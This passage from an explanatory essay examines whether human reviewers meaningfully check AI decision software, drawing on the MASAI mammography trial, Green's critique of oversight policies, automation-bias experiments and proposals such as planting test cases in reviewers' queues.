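| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings and had 29 percent more cancers detected, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether this group would also have more interval cancers, which would suggest that radiologists were missing tumours when they read alone. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher. It was 12 percent lower, with an uncertainty range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20 percent, but it doesn't establish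 that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but it should be interpreted with care. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have harmed the women who had them. It is reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, but Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

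The radiologists still made every decision to recall a woman, and at least one of them read every mammogram. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk band, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail for the first 80,000 women in the trial. The software placed 490 mammograms in the highest-risk band. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women, and 136 of them had cancer. If the software had made the decision, it might have recalled 301 more.

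Hernström and colleagues take these figures as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision. The radiologists probably did prevent many false alarms, but some of the women they didn't recall may have had cancer. MASAI also had no group in which the software decided alone, so although the trial shows that a second radiologist was unnecessary for most mammograms, it can't show how much the remaining radiologist added.

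The case for that radiologist is weakest for mammograms with the lowest scores. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists read 30,464 mammograms scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one for every 5,000. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, or about 100 hours per cancer. A health service might find more cancers by spending those hours on other patients, even if it could reasonably think that finding one is worth 100 hours.

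A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 went further and left low-risk mammograms without a radiologist's reading. According to the summary on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, more than the trial's design allowed. Those extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists did read, so they provide little evidence about whether leaving the others unread was a mistake. The risk cutoff for skipping the radiologist is also unsettled, and *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing it.

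Other health services can't assume they would get MASAI's results, because the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, estimates how well such software separates women with cancer from women without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average is about 0.89, but the plausible range for a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI support, according to Lund University. England is testing it first, in a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

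### What a reviewer needs

An organisation can influence c and f through the conditions in which its reviewers work. Some of these conditions may help explain why experiments on people working with AI have produced very mixed results.

For human review to help, the error has to be visible at the time of the decision. A caseworker can see that a payroll record has the wrong date of birth, but a parole officer can't see that a prisoner whom the software calls low-risk will commit a crime next year. A reviewer who has nothing to go on can only overturn outputs at random, so she is as likely to overturn any given correct output as any given wrong one. If every wrong decision does equal harm, her review would help only if the system were wrong more than half the time.

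The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't share the system's faults. Suppose half of an agency's cases are easy and half are hard. The software is wrong in 2 percent of the easy cases and 18 percent of the hard ones. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors in easy cases and 20 percent of those in hard cases. If the agency tests her on equal numbers of easy and hard errors, she will catch half of them. But 90 percent of the software's errors are in hard cases, so in her actual work she will catch only 26 percent.

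Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses the same problem in software security, where one AI model may write code and a similar model may check it. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. MASAI's radiologists read the image before turning on the marks, which gave them some independence, although they had already seen the risk score. A caseworker learns more from a payslip the software never had than from rereading the same file. In bail and child protection cases, too, the person deciding may know things the software doesn't, though that knowledge may not improve the decision.

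Time limits how much of this evidence a reviewer can use. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough for an experienced reader, because everything she needs is on the screen, but it wouldn't be enough to phone Nina's employer.

A reviewer's competence affects both c and f. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read a mammogram alone, and Lång and colleagues note that less experienced readers tend to raise more false alarms. Even a reviewer who is good at the underlying task may need training in how the software fails, because its mistakes can differ from those her colleagues make.

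None of this helps if the reviewer lacks the authority to change the result, because c is then zero however many errors she notices. EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. EDPS also notes that reviewers may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves right.

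Finally, reviewers need feedback. MASAI's radiologists could learn from the follow-up tests whether the women they recalled had cancer. Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may be one reason the gain in cancers found grew from 20 percent in the first 80,000 women to 29 percent in the whole trial. Performance can also get worse, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software once it has a good safety record. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring performance after a successful trial.

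Feedback is much harder to get in a welfare office. A caseworker who wrongly refuses an honest claimant may never hear about it, because many people don't appeal, and she could easily take their silence to mean she was right. Her agency could find out by investigating a random sample of her decisions. Without something like that, it can't estimate c or f, so it has no measured performance to justify keeping or removing her.

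## The view that human review is a false safeguard

An agency that has never measured whether its caseworkers correct errors can still tell the public that a person reviews every refusal. A politician who hears this may stop asking how often the software is wrong. Critics of human review think this reassurance is itself harmful, because it lets an agency use software the public would otherwise reject.

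Green (2022) makes the argument most fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. He argues that people are bad at this kind of oversight, and that rules requiring it make bad systems look acceptable.

### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

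Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk scores for criminal defendants and for families reported for child neglect. He sorted them by what they ask of the human:

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection regulation |
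| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many of the systems that worry people, because a person already makes the final decision in most courts and child welfare offices. An organisation can also avoid the restriction by hiring someone to approve everything. Twelve of these laws let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but they have to know about the right and can use it only after the harm has begun.

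Policies that emphasise discretion expect staff to override an algorithm's output when it is wrong. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for defendants, told staff to override the score where appropriate. Green replies that overrides only help if people make them in the right cases, and most of the studies he cites found that they didn't.

None of the seven documents that ask for "meaningful" input defines it precisely. Green finds three requirements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the output, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the output. He thinks most judges can already disagree with the output, but that the results have been poor. He doubts the other two requirements would help much, citing experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more and automation bias persisted after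 training.

### How weak review protects a bad system

Green's second objection is that officials and the public relax once they know a human is involved. His main example is the 2016 Wisconsin case about using COMPAS scores in sentencing. The state's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required warnings to accompany them and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and that the court's worries still apply if the scores do change sentences.

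This is a good objection to the court's reason for upholding that sentence, but a weaker one to the general rule, because a judge can let a score influence a close case without letting it settle every case.

Green argues more broadly that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they would trust it only if people often overrode it, or if it leaves out something the decision requires. That seems right for known faults, but an agency may still need a caseworker for circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as Nina's stay in hospital.

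Human review also lets an institution promote its software while avoiding responsibility for it. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed the investigators and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

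Better reviewers wouldn't address all of his concerns. Some people oppose police facial recognition because they don't want the police to track everyone, and a reviewer who removed every false match would make the tracking more effective and the system harder to oppose.

### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

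One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots mainly monitor the computers. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, which stalled the plane.

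The warnings then made things worse. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and was beginning to replace them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last moment. She says automation has made flying much safer, and she isn't opposed to it.

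Operators don't always take the blame. The manufacturer was held at fault when software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiries.

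A welfare caseworker is more exposed to blame than those technicians. Nina's file was on her screen, so the agency can say that she should have phoned the employer, even if it gave her two minutes per case. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage. It shows how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does.

### People who only seem to decide

Someone may also appear to have power over a decision when she has none. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate what people believe about a system from how it works:

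| | A person can influence the case | No person can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to decide** | A judge hears a trial | A clerk at a vehicle licensing office reads out the computer's refusal |
| **A machine seems to decide** | Hidden moderators remove posts from a website | A computer draws lottery numbers |

They call the clerk's situation "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older technology, such as a phone camera's shutter click. A driver may plead with the clerk for an exception, only to learn that the clerk can't grant one. The public also can't properly debate whether to automate a decision if it believes people still make it.

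Conversely, when human moderators are hidden, users blame an algorithm for a person's mistake and don't see the conditions in which the moderators work.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues don't think the appearance of human involvement is always wrong. A patient may want a doctor to deliver a fatal prognosis even if software produced it. This can be kind, as long as the hospital doesn't claim that the doctor checked the prognosis.

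The caseworker who signs 200 refusals a day falls between the judge and the clerk, because she could withhold her signature but never does. An agency can truthfully say she has the final decision, which makes her a more convincing false safeguard than the clerk. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares such uses of "human in the loop" to companies' misleading claims about the environment. It suggests asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

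### Predictions about a person's future

Some decisions give even a careful reviewer little to check. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that base decisions about people on machine-learning predictions about their futures. A college uses such a system if it admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everybody above a fixed test score.

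Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, a hiring platform and a lender. They identify seven flaws that they think developers can't easily fix. For example, a health programme used predicted healthcare costs to find the patients with the greatest needs, but people with poor access to care can have great needs and low costs. A correct prediction can also lead to a bad decision. If a court sets a high bail because someone may reoffend, the bail itself could make reoffending more likely. They conclude that these uses are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how they avoid the flaws.

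This is a particular problem for human review. Nina's caseworker can check whether a payslip exists. When a judge reads that a defendant has a 60 percent chance of being arrested again within two years, she can check his record and ask whether he has a job, but she can't check whether he will be arrested. If she detains him, she may never find out what he would have done. She can make her own prediction, but it may be no better than the software's.

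Judges had to make these predictions before they had risk scores, so removing the software doesn't remove the difficulty. Wang and colleagues also say their critique applies less strongly when a score is only one of several factors a person considers. An agency could use this concession as an excuse, by claiming that a judge weighs other factors when in practice the judge follows the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and all three co-authors of the critique helped write, addresses how to connect predictions to the choice of what to do about them.

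### Nine roles for a human in the loop

So far, the case against human review has mostly treated the reviewer as someone who catches errors. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons for including a person:

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the decision | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate because the patient refuses blood transfusions |
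| Resilience | Take over in a breakdown | A pilot takes control when the autopilot fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | An official hears a claimant before stopping her benefit |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A doctor takes responsibility for a diagnosis made with software |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | An agency adds a reviewer after public criticism |
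| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | A driver stays in a self-driving lorry |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

One person may have several of these roles, which require different powers. Crootof and colleagues say that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who only explains a decision must understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. People who believe in a right to a human decision would disagree, since they think Nina's answer should be able to affect the outcome.

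A reviewer who never corrects anything can still provide useful friction by slowing decisions down. Suppose a faulty update makes Nina's agency propose refusing all 10,000 of a month's claims, and five caseworkers each sign 200 refusals a day without reading them. On the first day, 1,000 refusals go out, and complaints may reach the managers in time to stop the other 9,000. Without the caseworkers, the agency could have sent all 10,000 overnight.

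Similarly, a caseworker may be no better than the software at detecting fraud but good at explaining a refusal, so that Nina knows which payslip to send with her appeal. An experiment that counted only corrected errors would not measure this help.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify the role of any human they require in the loop. Otherwise, nobody can tell what powers the person needs or whether the arrangement has worked. Stating the role also makes it harder to hide one purpose behind another. For example, members of a profession may say they are needed to catch errors when they mainly want to protect their jobs. If errors are the real concern, lawmakers could require better software instead.

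This answers part of Green's argument, because a reviewer who is bad at catching errors isn't necessarily a sham. But an agency that keeps caseworkers to explain its refusals shouldn't tell the public that the caseworkers protect claimants from mistakes.

### Deciding whether to use the system at all

Green wants to replace reliance on human oversight with institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm. It has to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as a ban on police facial recognition. It must then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

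| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must first test the combination. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public and then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency should proceed only if the results suggest that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can oversee the algorithm. It must also monitor the staff and the algorithm afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

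In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval to use surveillance technology. Federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final rule responds to them.

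Nina's agency would have to tell the public that its software wrongly refuses 2 in every 100 honest claims, and show how review by its caseworkers changes that rate. People who think performance should decide the matter could support most of the first stage, but they might not accept a fixed ban on a system that tests well, or a public vote against one.

### Approval doesn't pay Nina

Suppose the public approves the software after an open debate, and 10,000 honest people claim in a year. The software will wrongly refuse 200 of them. The vote may make the system more legitimate, but it doesn't give any of the 200 their money. To get it, they need someone who can look at a file and reverse a decision. Most voters will never claim the benefit, so they may also accept more errors than claimants would.

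Green doesn't propose simply removing human oversight, so this objection applies mainly to anyone who uses his argument to do so. But he says little in his two stages about how a wrongly refused claimant gets her case reopened, and some people will still need a review after the agency has improved its system.

Institutions can fail too, and Green himself provides some of the evidence. Before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it to ban several uses of AI. The Commission's proposal allowed most of these uses and labelled them "high-risk". Green also calls public participation in such decisions an open challenge. A council that relies on an agency's own report may approve a bad system, and its vote could create the same false sense of security as a caseworker's signature. The main advantage of Green's proposal is that it puts leaders' reasons on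 record, which makes it harder for them to blame a caseworker later.

Another reply is that reviewers may do badly because of how organisations treat them. The three requirements for meaningful input that Green finds don't include time, for example. Crootof and colleagues point to American railway rules that require designers to allow for operators' imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. They also cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, whose findings were wrong 93 percent of the time without a human reviewer and 44 percent of the time with one. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 percent is still terrible, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that reviewers were useless.

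Green accepts that it is an "open empirical question" how far better design can improve oversight. In one promising method, people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's. He doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem, because agencies often adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask those staff to check it. This is less of a problem when the staff have evidence that the software does not have.

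Green's summary of the evidence now needs qualifying. In 2022 he wrote that the vast majority of research suggested people couldn't reliably oversee algorithms, although he cited one study in which child welfare staff had overridden many errors. Wilson and colleagues describe a later analysis of more than 100 studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. But the combination did better where the AI didn't outperform people.

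That comparison is also stricter than asking whether a reviewer improves a system. If software is right in 80 percent of cases, a person in 90 percent and the two together in 85 percent, the combination is worse than the person alone but better than the software alone. An agency that would otherwise let the software decide would gain from adding the reviewer.

The later evidence supports Green's worry about agencies that buy software because it outperforms their staff. When the AI was better than the people, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

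## Whether reviewers notice when the machine is wrong

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when software they have reason to trust begins to fail. The task was to judge heart sounds, which doctors listen to partly to detect murmurs, the extra sounds made by turbulent blood. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each heard 40 recordings, in four blocks of ten. An AI system labelled every recording "normal" or "abnormal", and the participant gave the final answer.

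The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96 percent accurate in testing. They then made it less accurate with each block. It got nine of the ten recordings right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Participants got 81 percent of the answers right in the first block. They would have got 90 percent right by accepting every recommendation, so their overrides lowered their accuracy, as the inequality for when review helps would predict for a fairly accurate system. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, but participants still accepted 42 percent of them and so got 58 percent of the answers right. Anyone who had realised how bad the system was could have scored 100 percent by always giving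 the opposite answer.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the system together should do better than the system alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. Their participants did no better than the system alone when it was good, and did worse than they would have on their own when it was bad. In the last three blocks they did better than the system alone, so they must have caught some of its errors, but they would have done better still without it.

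Systems are rarely wrong every time, and subtler failures might be even harder to notice. Unlike a doctor in a clinic, the participants also had no patient to examine and little information beyond the sound. But doctors in clinics are often tired or in a hurry. More than a third of the participants hadn't finished medical school, though experience made no difference to the results.

### Answering before seeing the recommendation

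Green thought it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half their participants classify each recording first and then decide whether to revise their answer. The two groups did about equally well overall, but in the last block those who answered first did worse, getting 52 percent right against 65 percent for the others.

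The reviewers became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Their trust in the system fell more slowly, so they seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the software.

This was partly reasonable, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time on her own, believes that the system is right 96 percent of the time, and has no reason to think they make the same mistakes. In 1,000 cases, she should expect to disagree with it 224 times, and to be wrong in 192 of those cases while the system is wrong in 32. If she has to choose between the two answers, she should choose the system's, which will be right six times out of seven.

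The reviewer should be suspicious if she and the system disagree often. She should expect about two disagreements in every ten cases with a system that accurate, and eight with one that is always wrong. A reviewer who takes one case at a time may not keep count, but an organisation that records her first answers can. A sudden rise in disagreements shows that the software, the reviewers or the cases have changed, even before anyone knows who is right. This is a good reason to collect first answers even if they don't improve the decisions.

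Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than doctors who treat patients under time pressure. Sánchez gives the example of a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed how poorly the model performed, but when outside researchers tested it, it scored only 0.63, where chance is 0.5.

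### Following wrong advice

A reviewer can follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these commission errors and omission errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed how common commission errors can be. They had 27 radiologists grade how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

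| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw the suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done alone. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that more research is needed, not as proof.

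Experience may offer less protection against omission errors. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without software that detects possible cancers. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have looked less carefully where it had found nothing.

A language model can also give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the answer more persuasive than a label or a score. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.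 For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning. The group given correct advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group given planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

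It is debatable whether this trial measures automation bias. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on the research, describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those physicians had correct advice. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. A physician who ignored the wrong recommendation but would have missed the diagnosis on her own would still have scored lower than a colleague given a correct recommendation.

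A comparison group without AI would separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included such a baseline. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to well below the baseline, so bad advice itself seems to do harm.

The term "automation bias" implies that people checked less carefully than they should have, which a final score can't show. A doctor who knows a system is more accurate than she is may sensibly follow it in close cases, including some where it is wrong. She shows automation bias if she ignores evidence she could easily have checked.

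Reviewers may miss even the worst errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions with a recommendation from either an algorithm or another person, and some could adjust it. Participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations. The option to adjust made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but it also made the decisions less accurate. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the task, and a caseworker with a payslip in front of her might do better.

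Doctors in real clinics may also be harder to sway than participants in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which some doctors received assessments written by a chatbot. The researchers could barely distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors who received no assessment, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but their notes would look just as similar if they had ignored its assessments or if those assessments mostly matched what they would have decided anyway.

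### Rejecting good advice

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe cases often need a valve replacement. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five American cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without AI. Experts had judged that 100 of the patients had severe stenosis, and the AI flagged all 100.

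The cardiologists identified 79.4 percent of the severe cases on their own and 83.8 percent with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They missed severe cases most often when the pressure difference across the valve was low, because the usual warning sign is then absent. They identified 66.4 percent of those cases on their own and only 71.7 percent with the AI, although it showed the correct answer every time. None of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's recommendation. They read the scans 24 percent faster with the AI.

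A cardiologist had some reason to doubt any one of the AI's flags, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on stubbornness. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 patients whose stenosis the experts had judged moderate, which means that by the experts' standard, 18 of its 118 flags were wrong. Playford and colleagues, who developed the system, point out that those 18 patients had signs of heart damage and might benefit from a closer look.

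The researchers suspect that long-standing habits explain much of the resistance. When they excluded one cardiologist who had not improved, the other four showed a significant gain. This is weak evidence, because they chose whom to exclude after seeing the results.

Physicians have also made poor use of language models. Sánchez describes a trial in which they scored 76 percent on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

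Reviewers need a way to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Telling them to trust the software more or less can't solve both the problem of rejecting correct outputs and the problem of accepting wrong ones. More trust would have helped the cardiologists who rejected correct flags, but it would have hurt the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions.

### When a pair beats both partners

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that qualifies Green's conclusions, combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two of the experiments show how much the result depends on who is stronger:

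| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones lacked the skill to judge when the AI was wrong. People who were good at identifying birds could keep their own answer when they were sure and use the AI's when they weren't. Vaccaro and her co-authors think this is why human-AI pairs tended to gain where people were better at the task than the AI. They also found that pairs did better on tasks such as writing than on tasks that required a decision.

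The averages come from very different experiments, nearly all of which predate AI agents. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, so people now outperform it on fewer tasks. A reviewer's general ability is therefore likely to matter less than whether she has her own evidence.

People also defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Verification is easy in colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination and the doctor can immediately take a closer look. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Checking a false alarm takes the doctor a few seconds, while a caseworker who wants to verify a fraud score may have to spend a morning on the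 phone.

### Errors that hardly ever happen

Before Green, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with asking people to check a machine that outperforms them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep watching for a rare event for only about half an hour. Someone who only monitors the machine also gets less practice at the task, so they may be worse at it when the machine fails.

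Some evidence of this loss of skill comes from medicine. Sánchez reports on a study of doctors who began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. In colonoscopies they did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the change to 22.4 percent after it. The study only compared the periods before and after the doctors adopted AI, so something else may have changed as well.

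People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are paying attention, because they become quicker to decide that it isn't there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did.

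Even experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this by slipping mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

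This suggests that most experiments on human oversight make reviewers look better than they are. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of their later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of theirs. Suppose a caseworker reviews 50 proposed refusals a day from software that is wrong once in 200 cases. She will see a wrong refusal about every four days, after 199 correct ones. As the software improves, errors become rarer and harder for her to catch.

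Airports have dealt with this problem by planting fake weapons for screeners to find. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she spotted it. The airport learns how many of these she misses, and she sees weapons more often than she would from passengers' bags alone. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare targets afterwards.

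Small tests with faulty decision aids are also encouraging. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant using software that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

A welfare agency could do something similar by putting invented claims in its caseworkers' queues, each with a recommendation known to be wrong, and removing them before anyone acts on them. It could then directly estimate the share of errors its reviewers correct, which it can't do from appeals. Language models have made such cases easy to write. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 trainee radiologists that used synthetic patients, and suggests that hospitals could run similar tests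 before using a system on real patients.

However, the invented cases have to be as hard to spot as the software's real mistakes, or a caseworker could pass every test and still miss most real errors. If managers use the results to punish caseworkers, the caseworkers may learn to look for signs of a test instead of signs of an error.

### Training, explanations and warnings

Training makes people better at using AI, but it protects them less well against its mistakes. In a trial mentioned by KAUST, a course on AI raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when they received wrong advice. Knowing the subject may help more. Among the 20 trainee radiologists, those further into their specialist training had about a tenth of the others' odds of automation bias, although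 the group was too small to give a precise figure.

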